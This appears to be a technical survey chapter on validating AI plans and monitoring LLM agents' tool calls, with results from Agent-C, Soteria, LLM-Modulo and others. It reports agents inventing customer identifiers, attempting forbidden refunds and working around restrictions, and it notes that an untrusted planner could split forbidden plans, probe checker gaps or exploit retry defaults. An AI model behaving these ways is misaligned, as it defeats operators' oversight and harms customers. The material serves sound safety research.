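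Adding three German traffic rules to the strictest check raised the share of time steps with emergency braking in lighter traffic from 3.8% to 25.9% and cut the average distance covered from 114 to 86 metres. Lin and colleagues explain that many runs began with the cars too close together, so the car first had to brake to create a legal gap.

To calculate where the car itself could go, Lin and colleagues simplify it to a point that can make every movement the real car can make, and some that it can't. Although overestimating what other cars can do makes a checker more cautious, this overestimate makes it more lenient, because an action might pass when the point could avoid a collision but the real car could not. The guarantee therefore depends on the emergency path, which the system calculates separately.

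### The Simplex architecture

Keeping a safe alternative ready is an older idea. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who described the Simplex architecture, a system that switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, trusted one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the architecture's first purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems.

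For example, a fast but complicated program sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result fails either test, a slow but proven program sorts the original list again. The final result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

A moving machine is harder to protect because it can't go back to its original state. Suppose a car with the same brakes and reaction time as before is travelling towards a wall at 13.9 metres per second and needs 28.3 metres to stop. If the system hands control to the simple controller 20 metres from the wall, the car will crash even though that controller works perfectly.

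The module that decides when to switch therefore needs an estimate of the states from which the simple controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this requirement as what limits a safe switching rule. If the estimate includes too many states, the switch comes too late, and if it includes too few, the complex controller rarely acts. The module can also return control to the complex controller once the danger has passed, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. Some variants check a sequence of commands in advance and use a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time, which is similar to what Pek and colleagues do.

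The fallback can share the main system's mistakes. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the checker may approve a path that hits the cyclist, and the emergency path may do the same. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, so that a learned system and a safety component cooperate to identify what is around the vehicle.

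The hospital could use the same arrangement by requiring a safe fallback for every point in the robot's plan. Until the robot unlocks the ward door, the fallback is to stop and keep hold of the drug. After that, the fallback is to lock the door, from whichever side the robot is on, and wait with the drug in its gripper. The validator can check each of these short plans along with the main one. If a trolley blocks the way, the robot can then stop safely, provided that the lock works and the trolley hasn't wedged the door open.

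## From verdict to action: rejection, repair and blocking

A validator's verdict has no effect until a person or program acts on it. Suppose the validator rejects the hospital robot's plan because the ward door is still locked at step 3. The hospital can discard the plan, send the objection back to the planner and ask for a better plan, or let the robot start and rely on a runtime monitor to stop it at the door. Most recent research on this choice concerns language-model agents that call software tools, for example to cancel a flight or refund an order. Each of their actions is a tool call, and a plan is an arrangement of these calls.

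### Propose, check, revise

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, described a loop called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and separate programs called critics check them:

1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. If a critic needs the plan in another format, a translator converts it. This is often a language model too.
3. The critics check the plan. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether it is correct. Soft critics, which may be language models, comment on style and preferences.
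4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the user or the robot.
5. Otherwise, a controller merges the objections into one message and the language model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

An objection can be a bare "no", a single error, a list of all the errors or a suggested repair. For the hospital robot, the repair would be to insert unlock(ward-door, corridor) before step 3. A critic that suggests repairs has to do some planning, so it is more complicated than VAL. But a bad suggestion does little harm, because the revised plan goes back through the hard critics. Detailed objections are riskier with an untrusted planner, since they help it learn which errors the checker misses.

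Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself. People help write the domain model once per domain and complete the specification once per task. Someone who kept prompting the language model by hand would soon run out of time and might unknowingly steer it to the right answer.

### What the loop guarantees

The LLM-Modulo loop returns a plan only if the hard critics accept it. If those critics are sound, every plan it returns satisfies the specification in the domain model, however bad the language model is at planning. Completeness still depends on the language model, because the loop can't find a plan that the language model never proposes.

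With VAL as the critic, a language model solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking tasks within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the actions and facts had misleading names. The plans the loop returned were valid in both cases.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on 180 requests for travel itineraries with budgets and other constraints. GPT-4o solved 8.3% of them in one attempt and 23.9% within ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 4.4% to 25.0%. The critics were the benchmark's own scoring code, so any itinerary they accepted automatically counted as correct, and the test could not have revealed a faulty critic.

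The gain was also smaller than it may look. If each attempt had an independent 8.3% chance of success, ten attempts would solve 58% of the requests even without feedback. GPT-4o's much lower figure suggests that it kept failing on the same requests, an example of limited completeness.

These results are now out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, and reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 small block-stacking tasks but only 23.6% of 110 larger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more competition tasks than the best classical planner, so the premise that models cannot plan no longer holds.

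The soundness argument does not depend on that premise, and Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL. Impossible tasks show why plans still need checking. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block-stacking tasks with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound validator would reject all 54. A better planner needs fewer rounds, but the validator still does the same work on each plan.

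### Objections in the middle of a run

LLM-Modulo checks a finished plan, whereas *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, including Kambhampati, 2026) checks the model's work while it is still reasoning. At regular intervals, the system asks a copy of the model for the facts the checkers need, such as its latest move in a maze. Ordinary programs test those facts while the original model continues reasoning. If they find an error, the system deletes what the model has written since the copy was made, adds the objection and lets the model continue from there. Tool calls that change a database must wait until their check is complete. If five corrections fail, the system returns "No solution".

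Extracting facts from free-form reasoning is another translation that could go wrong, but Bhat and colleagues found errors in only 0.04% of the maze states and in none of 14,600 tool calls.

They also had Claude Opus 4.7 write the checkers from each benchmark's policy document. These are the average scores of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, on customer-service tasks for a phone company:

| Rules enforced | Score |
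|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the policy document | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules found by studying earlier runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus a check that the agent has made all the calls the request needs | 87.7% |

Most of the improvement came from rules that were not in the policy document. For example, the policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark's expected answer was exactly 2 GB. A checker that requires exactly 2 GB raises the score by encoding that answer, which is useful but doesn't make the agent safer. The rise from 32.2% to 42.1% is more relevant to oversight, because a hospital would have its written policy but no answer key.

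### Rules for tool calls

Many agent monitors check one call at a time. AgentSpec lets developers write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking or recording the call. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by household agents, and each rule took milliseconds to check.

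Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can also refer to earlier calls and to records in a database. One rule for an online shop, slightly simplified, is:

```
before(get_order_details(order),
       f: find_user_id_by_email(email),
       output(f) == owner(order))
```

Agent-C checks an agent's tool calls against rules, such as a rule that the agent may read an order only after it has used an email address to look up the customer who owns that order. Each time the agent writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run so far, and a solver tests whether the extended record obeys every rule. If it doesn't, the agent has to write something else. With an open model, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument. With a commercial model, it has to request the whole call again, because the probabilities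 of all the possible next words aren't available.

In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human. Across all tests, Sonnet 4.5's conformance (how often it followed the rules) rose from 77.4% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Completion could rise because a rejected call led to another attempt instead of ending the task.

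AgentSpec performed worse in these tests than in its developers' own. It raised the average conformance of agents with open models from 37.8% to 82.3%, while Agent-C raised it to 100%. One likely reason is that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. A monitor can score perfectly on the rules its language can express and still fail to enforce many others that a shop needs.

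Checking one call at a time can also let an agent reach a point where it can neither finish the task nor undo what it has done, even if each call was allowed when the agent made it. Checking the whole plan could find that problem before the agent starts.

### How Soteria checks a plan

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present Soteria, a system that combines a check of the whole plan with a monitor. The planner has to write its plan as a guarded transition system, which is a flowchart that a program can read. Each stage can lead to others through a tool call, and a guard is a condition that decides which way to go. In one of their examples, an airline customer wants to cancel a reservation and the planner submits this plan:

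| Stage | Tool call | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Count the hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | none | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, Refuse if hours > 24 |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, and checks three things:

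- Every call meets the tool's precondition. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount.
- The plan can't get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and at every decision some guard must be true. Here "≤ 24" and "> 24" cover every case. With "< 24" and "> 24", the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours.
- Every possible run obeys the policy.

At each stage, the prover keeps a formula that describes everything that could be known by that point in the plan, so it does not have to try every number of hours. It builds the formula from the guards and each tool's guarantees about its results. If a real tool later violates one of these guarantees, Soteria stops the run, because the proof relied on that guarantee.

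The example plan fails the policy check. The airline doesn't allow a cancellation if the customer has already flown part of the trip, which He and colleagues write as a rule about pairs of calls:

```
∀ c: cancel  ∃ d: check_no_flown
    d before c  ∧  d.reservation = c.reservation  ∧  d.result = true
```

To test this, Soteria keeps a log of the calls along each path through the flowchart. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no check for flights already flown, so the plan breaks the rule. The planner receives a message naming the broken rule, and it has up to eight attempts to repair the plan. The log also records where each value came from, so a rule can require the agent to take the refund amount from the reservation instead of making it up.

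Plans may not contain loops, but they can include ready-made procedures that have already passed the checks, such as the standard steps for a refund. In one test with these procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed every check within the allowed attempts. Without them, 38 of 60 did.

If the planner runs out of attempts, Soteria goes ahead with the best plan it has. That would be too risky without the monitor, which checks every call against the same rules just before it runs and blocks any call that would break one. After a block, the agent receives the reason and the rest of the flowchart.

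### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested Soteria with four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and terminal commands. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Where two figures appear, the left is the share of tasks completed and the right is the share completed without breaking a rule. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call.

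| System | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.0% → 52.0% | 53.5% → 46.5% | 30.2% → 11.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 70.0% → 54.0% | 43.0% → 38.6% | 20.9% → 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% → 56.0% | 44.7% → 37.7% | 27.9% → 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria's success rate on the airline tasks was 88.0%, against 56.0% for the best alternative. Its lead was even larger on the retail tasks, but that had less to do with safety. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it had Soteria's flowchart to follow.

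The results on Toolathlon are less favourable to Soteria, which completed only 18.6% of the tasks, compared with 30.2% for the unguarded agent. Soteria comes out ahead only when tasks completed while breaking a rule don't count as successes. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, so an agent that wrote the right file but didn't reread it would not count as successful. Whether Soteria did better depends on how much the user cares about such precautions.

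The main results also come from a single run of each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, and allowed the planner only three revisions. Soteria then succeeded on 50.8% of the tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. They differed much more clearly in broken rules, with none under Soteria and an average of 4.4 per run under AgentSpec.

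Making a new plan after each customer message is expensive. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a monitor. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria more than halved the cost.

### The monitor did most of the work

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
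|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + checks on the plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + ready-made procedures | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Checking the plan in advance cut violations only from 13 to 10 for one model and from 27 to 24 for the other, while the monitor reduced both to zero.

This probably happened because the agent did not have to follow the plan. In these tests, Soteria gave the agent the flowchart as guidance but let it call any tool. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed the checks once it had the ready-made procedures, so most of the 12 remaining violations probably happened when the agent departed from the plan. Accepting a plan is only useful if the system then carries out the actions the validator checked.

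Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the verified plan. This mode would also block harmless departures, such as looking up a second reservation because the customer asked about it. A hospital robot whose controller only carries out the accepted list works more like strict mode, so the small effect of plan checking in these tests is weak evidence about its value for such a robot.

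The monitor also seems to have helped the agents finish their tasks within the rules. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, but without it, Gemini broke a rule in more than a third of the tasks it completed. After being blocked, Gemini could apparently often find a permitted way to reach the same result.

Plan checking still matters for rules that require a later action, because a monitor can't enforce those rules by blocking. On Toolathlon, for example, the check can reject a flowchart in which the agent writes a file and never reads it back.

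### Zero violations of which rules?

Soteria's 100% conformance means the agents obeyed the rules as encoded. He et al. counted violations with the same formulas the monitor enforces, so a working monitor was bound to score close to 100%. If they had left out a rule or written it wrongly, neither the monitor nor the count would have revealed the mistake.

A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents, and the researchers then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas in all. When they audited the results, they still had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones. That is a modest amount of work for an airline, but even careful readers of a short policy made mistakes, which they found only by looking at what the agents had done.

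An example from He and colleagues suggests that their formulas may still leave a gap. The airline lets customers cancel a business-class reservation at any time. An unguarded agent upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the reservation. This run got full marks on the benchmark, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their two formulas about cancellations and five about changes to reservations do not appear to forbid it. An agent could pay for the upgrade with the customer's card, look up the reservation again, confirm that no flight had been flown and cancel. The lookup would show a business-class reservation, so this sequence would satisfy the formulas.

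### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about blocking. They ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version the agent acted alone. In the other two, the same model also served as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject a call and ask for another. One of these verifiers had only general instructions, and the other also had the airline's or shop's rules. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed without breaking a rule:

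| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This is the "tax" in the paper's title. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier caught as many as 94% of forbidden calls, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. They conclude that the agents could not find a permitted alternative after a rejection.

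However, the verifiers did not cause the low success. Safe success was already between 0.0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and neither verifier lowered it in any setting. With GPT-OSS-20B and no verifier, every completed task involved a violation.

Most violations were invented identifiers. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the benchmark's database accepted the invented details. GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail episodes. The verifier's instructions were to approve every search for a customer's identity, so a verifier that followed them would have approved the John Doe search.

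Sah and colleagues suggest having a program reject any identifier that does not appear in earlier tool results. The program would also have to accept identifiers the customer supplies, but it would not need a language model's judgement. Soteria already records where values came from, which allows rules of this kind.

If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, and Sah and colleagues found that treating those episodes as failures barely changed the results. The rule would be dangerous with an untrusted planner, which could get any action carried out by proposing it three times. Bhat and colleagues' system instead returns "No solution", which is a safer default.

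The study is good evidence that a small language model is a poor verifier of its own tool calls, but weak evidence about blocking in general. In Soteria's tests, adding a monitor with coded rules raised safe success, but those tests also used stronger models, different rules and a newer version of the benchmark, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

A comparison within He and colleagues' study is more informative because it kept the agent, tasks and policy the same. Over five runs of the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 30.6 violations with no monitor, 21.2 with a language model as judge and 4.4 with AgentSpec's coded rules. Its success rates were 35.2%, 37.6% and 48.0%, respectively. The coded rules had an advantage, because they came from the same formulas the study used to count violations. Still, a gap this large suggests that the kind of checker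 matters a great deal.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used a version of GRADE, a system from medicine, to grade the evidence for nine claims in this field. Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four problems: weak study design, conflicting results, tests unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine ended at "Very Low", which means larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These seven include the claims that monitors achieve 100% conformance, based on Agent-C and AgentSpec, and that enforcement reduces safe success, based only on Sah and colleagues.

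The low grade for the verifier tax seems right, but the claim is misstated. Sah and colleagues' own figures show safe success staying low with a verifier, not falling because of it. Agents invented identifiers just as readily when nothing was blocking them, although Dantas and colleagues suggest that they do so to get around a block.

Soteria is not among the studies behind these grades. It adds more tasks and newer models, but two of its three benchmarks again simulate airline and shop customers. The strongest result for coded monitors is that they stop violations of the rules they encode. This hardly needs more data, because it follows from how the monitors work. It remains uncertain how much useful work agents can still do under such rules, and how many important rules the formulas leave out.

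Systems in everyday use may also check something other than a plan. Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production, according to Dantas and colleagues. One part looks for messages that try to manipulate the agent, another uses a language model to check the agent's reasoning for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal, and a third scans the code the agent writes for security flaws. On a benchmark of such attacks, LlamaFirewall cut their success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. But it does not enforce rules about the order of actions, so it could not require an agent to identify a customer before opening an order.

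## What passes the check when the goal is only partly formalized

A plan that passes a sound checker can still do harm if the hospital cares about something that nobody wrote down. This is true even if every rule means what its author intended, the domain model is accurate and the robot carries out exactly the plan that the checker accepted.

The hospital's robot is in intensive care when a patient in the ward needs a dose of a drug. The pharmacy has ten doses, and a cupboard in intensive care has one. Both rooms open onto the corridor. The goal is to have a dose in the ward, and the ward door must be locked whenever the robot isn't holding a dose. Delivering the dose from the cupboard takes six actions: pick up the dose, move to the corridor, unlock the ward door, move to the ward, lock the door and put the dose down. Delivering one from the pharmacy takes eight.

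Both plans satisfy the specification, and a planner that looks for short plans will choose the first. Twenty minutes later, a patient in intensive care needs the drug and the cupboard is empty. The domain model correctly predicted the empty cupboard. After the first action, the validator's list of facts no longer included a dose there, but no rule mentioned the cupboard, so the validator accepted the plan.

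### What escapes

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change to the state that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly call for. Emptying the cupboard is a side effect, and so is the harmless change in the robot's own location. Harm can also get past a sound checker in other ways:

| What escapes | Example |
|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot takes the last dose from intensive care. |
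| Unstated priorities | The robot saves battery power by making an urgent delivery wait. |
| Harm spread over several plans | Each plan takes one dose from a cupboard, until none are left. |
| Effects after the plan ends | The robot leaves a drug on a warm table, where it spoils overnight. |
| Effects on what people know or can choose | Nurses still believe the cupboard has a dose, and can no longer choose to use it. |

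Harm spread over several plans can pass the check because the validator checks each plan separately, starting from the current state. If a medicine cupboard held 12 doses and a rule let each plan take only one, 12 valid plans would still empty it. A running total kept across plans would prevent this, but someone has to think of counting doses. An untrusted planner could also deliberately split a forbidden plan into permitted pieces.

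A richer domain model doesn't automatically catch harm that comes later. Given a PDDL+ model of how drugs spoil, VAL would compute that the drug on the table goes bad but still accept the plan, because a spoiled drug also satisfies the goal at(drug, ward).

The robot made the nurses' accurate belief about the cupboard inaccurate by moving the dose, without telling anyone anything false. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) calls this kind of unintended change to what someone knows or believes an epistemic side effect. Most domain models have no facts about beliefs.

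### Getting the priorities wrong

A specification that lists everything that matters is still inadequate if it gets the priorities wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study goals that include every attribute people care about and always reward having more of each, but may weigh them differently than people do.

For example, suppose the hospital scores the robot's work on speed and quietness, and the two scores must satisfy speed² + quietness² ≤ 100. If the true value is 2 × speed + quietness, the best choice is a speed of 8.9 and a quietness of 4.5, which is worth 22.4. A planner with the two weights swapped would choose a speed of 4.5 and a quietness of 8.9, worth only 17.9.

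The result can be worse than that. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that for any efficient outcome, however little people like it, some goal that rewards every attribute ranks that outcome above all others. Here the worst efficient outcome is perfect quietness and no speed, worth 10. The theorem shows that such goals exist but, as Cross and colleagues point out, not that they are likely.

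### Why a more capable planner makes this worse

Suppose 1,000 plans satisfy a specification, and only the shortest does harm. A planner that returns the first valid plan it happens to find has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning the harmful one, but a planner that always finds the shortest plan will return it every time, even though harm is not part of its objective.

Cross and colleagues have an example that shows the change in between. An agent controls two railway switches, so it can leave them in four positions. One position makes two trains collide. People value the four positions at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the crash. The agent's values are the same except that it gives the crash 1.0. In one model of optimization, the agent starts with equal chances of choosing each position and then multiplies each chance by e^(*k* × value), rescaling so that they add up to 1. The number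 *k* measures how powerfully the agent optimizes. Working out the results gives:

| Optimizing power *k* | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The agent makes the same mistake in every row. With a weak optimizer the trains usually don't crash, while with a strong one they almost always do. A rule against collisions would prevent this, but railways have many more than two switches, and each added switch doubles the number of possible combinations of switch positions.

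Current models also sometimes get around the rules they are given. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### What happens to attributes that the goal omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about incomplete goals. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever, and each has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of the attributes and improves the world by that measure for as long as it can.

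Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal does mention. That would increase its score, so the state would not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and its software maximizes the sum of the first two. Moving to 4, 4, 5.8 and 5.8 raises the total to 19.6, so the software seems to be working. But it continues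 until it reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. They found that the overall value rose and then fell, or only fell, whichever two attributes the goal included.

Gains in the attributes a goal includes can outweigh losses in those it omits. Their second theorem gives a condition under which the losses eventually outweigh the gains. For any level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be compact. Roughly, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the resulting state is either infeasible or worth less than *u*. When this holds, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing an incomplete goal eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

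Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because in practice an attribute may not be able to fall very far. In his example, the value is *x* + *y*, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. A robot with the incomplete goal of maximizing only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. The value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2. The condition is too strong because no value function with a lowest possible value can satisfy it, and incomplete goals can plainly do harm even when value has a lower limit.

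Neth suggests a simpler condition: some attribute omitted from the goal is above its minimum now, and any possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this holds, the first theorem implies that optimizing the incomplete goal must eventually leave people worse off than when they started. It seems plausible that a hospital meets this condition, since there must be several things whose complete loss no improvement in delivery times could make up for.

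These theorems apply only loosely to plans. They describe a robot that keeps improving its score, but a robot that has delivered its dose has reached its goal and can stop. Its planner's incentive to sacrifice omitted attributes comes from whatever else it minimizes, such as the number of actions, which is why it took the dose from the nearer cupboard. A hospital that asks for any valid plan is therefore safer than one that asks for the fastest, though a planner with preferences of its own would still be a risk.

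### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a checker accepts every good plan and 1% of the bad ones. If the checker is sound, those false acceptances come from gaps in the specification. They are harmful plans that break no written rule. How much an acceptance is worth then depends on the planner:

| Out of 1,000 proposals | 90% of proposals good | 1% of proposals good |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans, all accepted | 900 | 10 |
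| Bad plans proposed | 100 | 990 |
| Bad plans accepted | 1 | 9.9 |
| Share of accepted plans that are bad | 0.1% | 49.7% |

In general, if *g* is the share of proposals that are good and *f* is the rate of false acceptance, the share of accepted plans that are bad is:

```
f(1 − g) / (g + f(1 − g))
```

The checker is the same in both columns. A hospital that has had one bad plan among 900 accepted plans can't assume that the rate will stay the same if it changes planners.

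Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad plan will pass, as the calculation with GPT-5's error rate showed. If the planner submits 100 different bad plans and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, again about 63%. Limiting the planner to five attempts cuts this to about 5%, but it will sometimes give up on a task that a sixth attempt would have solved.

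Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the chance that a harmful plan passes. A validator always gives the same verdict on the same plan, so submitting one bad plan 100 times is no more likely to succeed than submitting it once. If the 100 plans differ only in trivial ways, they probably all pass or all fail, and the chance that any passes stays near 1%. But a planner that works out that no rule mentions the cupboard can get a harmful plan accepted on the first attempt, and on every later attempt until somebody adds the missing rule.

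### Judging the decision and judging the steps

SafeActBench, a test of language-model agents, shows how much a score can depend on what the specification includes. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the test, which has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only has to decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to investigate with software tools and then act or refrain, and a program checks whether it took the required steps.

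For example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent might refund the right charge for the right amount without confirming that it was a duplicate. A check of the final result would pass this run, but SafeActBench fails it. The evidence must also concern the right charge. Reading an amount of $49.99 on one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two amounts match.

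Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, and GLM-5.2, running in its own developer's software, both scored 97.7% when only their decisions counted, so a test of decisions alone would have ranked them as equals. When the required steps counted too, Claude Opus 5 scored between 60.3% and 65.9%, depending on the type of task, and GLM-5.2 scored between 12.1% and 34.3%.

Those scores come from different cases, and the tasks with steps are also harder in other ways. Lin and colleagues therefore tested three of the systems on the same cases in both forms. Each system was right at least 95% of the time when it only had to decide, but at most 52% of the time when it had to investigate and act.

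The agents usually went wrong by acting before they had all the required evidence. In tasks that called for a single action, between 37.0% and 66.9% of their attempts to act were premature in this way. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten systems tested acted correctly at least 93% of the time. When the researchers made a decisive record unavailable in a further experiment, three systems still acted in about half of the runs.

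SafeActBench tests agents rather than plan checkers, and a low score doesn't measure damage, since a refund made without enough evidence may still be correct and harm nobody. But the results suggest that rules about the final state alone would miss many unsupported actions. "Confirm that the charge is a duplicate before refunding it" is an ordinary ordering rule that a validator could enforce. Most of the work is in deciding what evidence each action needs. SafeActBench specifies this for every case, but a hospital would have to do it for itself.

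### Permitting only listed changes

The hospital could list everything that a plan may change, instead of what it must not do. For a delivery, the list might be the robot's location, one more dose in the ward and one fewer in the pharmacy. The validator compares the first state with the last and rejects the plan if anything else differs. The six-step plan now fails because it changes the contents of the cupboard, even without a specific rule about cupboards.

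Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this idea. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the goal values the remaining attributes as people do, any improvement in the robot's score is a real improvement. They add that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. A validator's task is easier because it only compares two lists of facts, but it can protect only what the domain model represents.

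The comparison takes almost no computation, but people have to write the list of permitted changes, and the list rules out some plans. In one task that Klassen and colleagues tested, an ordinary plan had 17 side effects, and the plan with the fewest still had 13. A hospital with a task like that would have to permit all 13 or give up on the task. A permitted change can also be harmful, for example when the pharmacy is down to its last dose. Comparing only the first and last states would also miss a robot that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes and then moves away.

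An agent rewarded for keeping the world as it was may also resist changes it didn't cause, a warning Klassen and colleagues repeat from a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. A robot could keep the hospital closer to its original state by stopping a nurse from restocking the cupboard. It would be better to compare the final state with what would have happened without the robot, but that requires a model of what the nurse would have done.

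### Planning to avoid side effects

Klassen and colleagues argue that the important side effects are those that stop others from doing what they want. They illustrate this with a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't cross the oil, so if the truck takes the direct route, a beaver can't reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon can't reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and with the right plan it still reaches the factory while making only one of the animals' three goals impossible.

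To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the task so that an ordinary planner can solve it. The planner must first reach the original goal. It then saves the resulting state and lets each other agent try to reach its own goal from there, restoring the saved state after each try. Each goal that the plan leaves unreachable adds a penalty, so the plan with the lowest total penalty blocks the fewest goals. A simpler version penalizes every changed fact instead.

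These are some of the results:

| Task | Goals of others | Blocked by an ordinary plan | Blocked by the plan with fewest changes | Blocked by the goal-preserving plan | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| Floor tiles, first task | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 58.9 |
| Floor tiles, third task | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 99.7 |
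| Storage, third task | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 17.1 |

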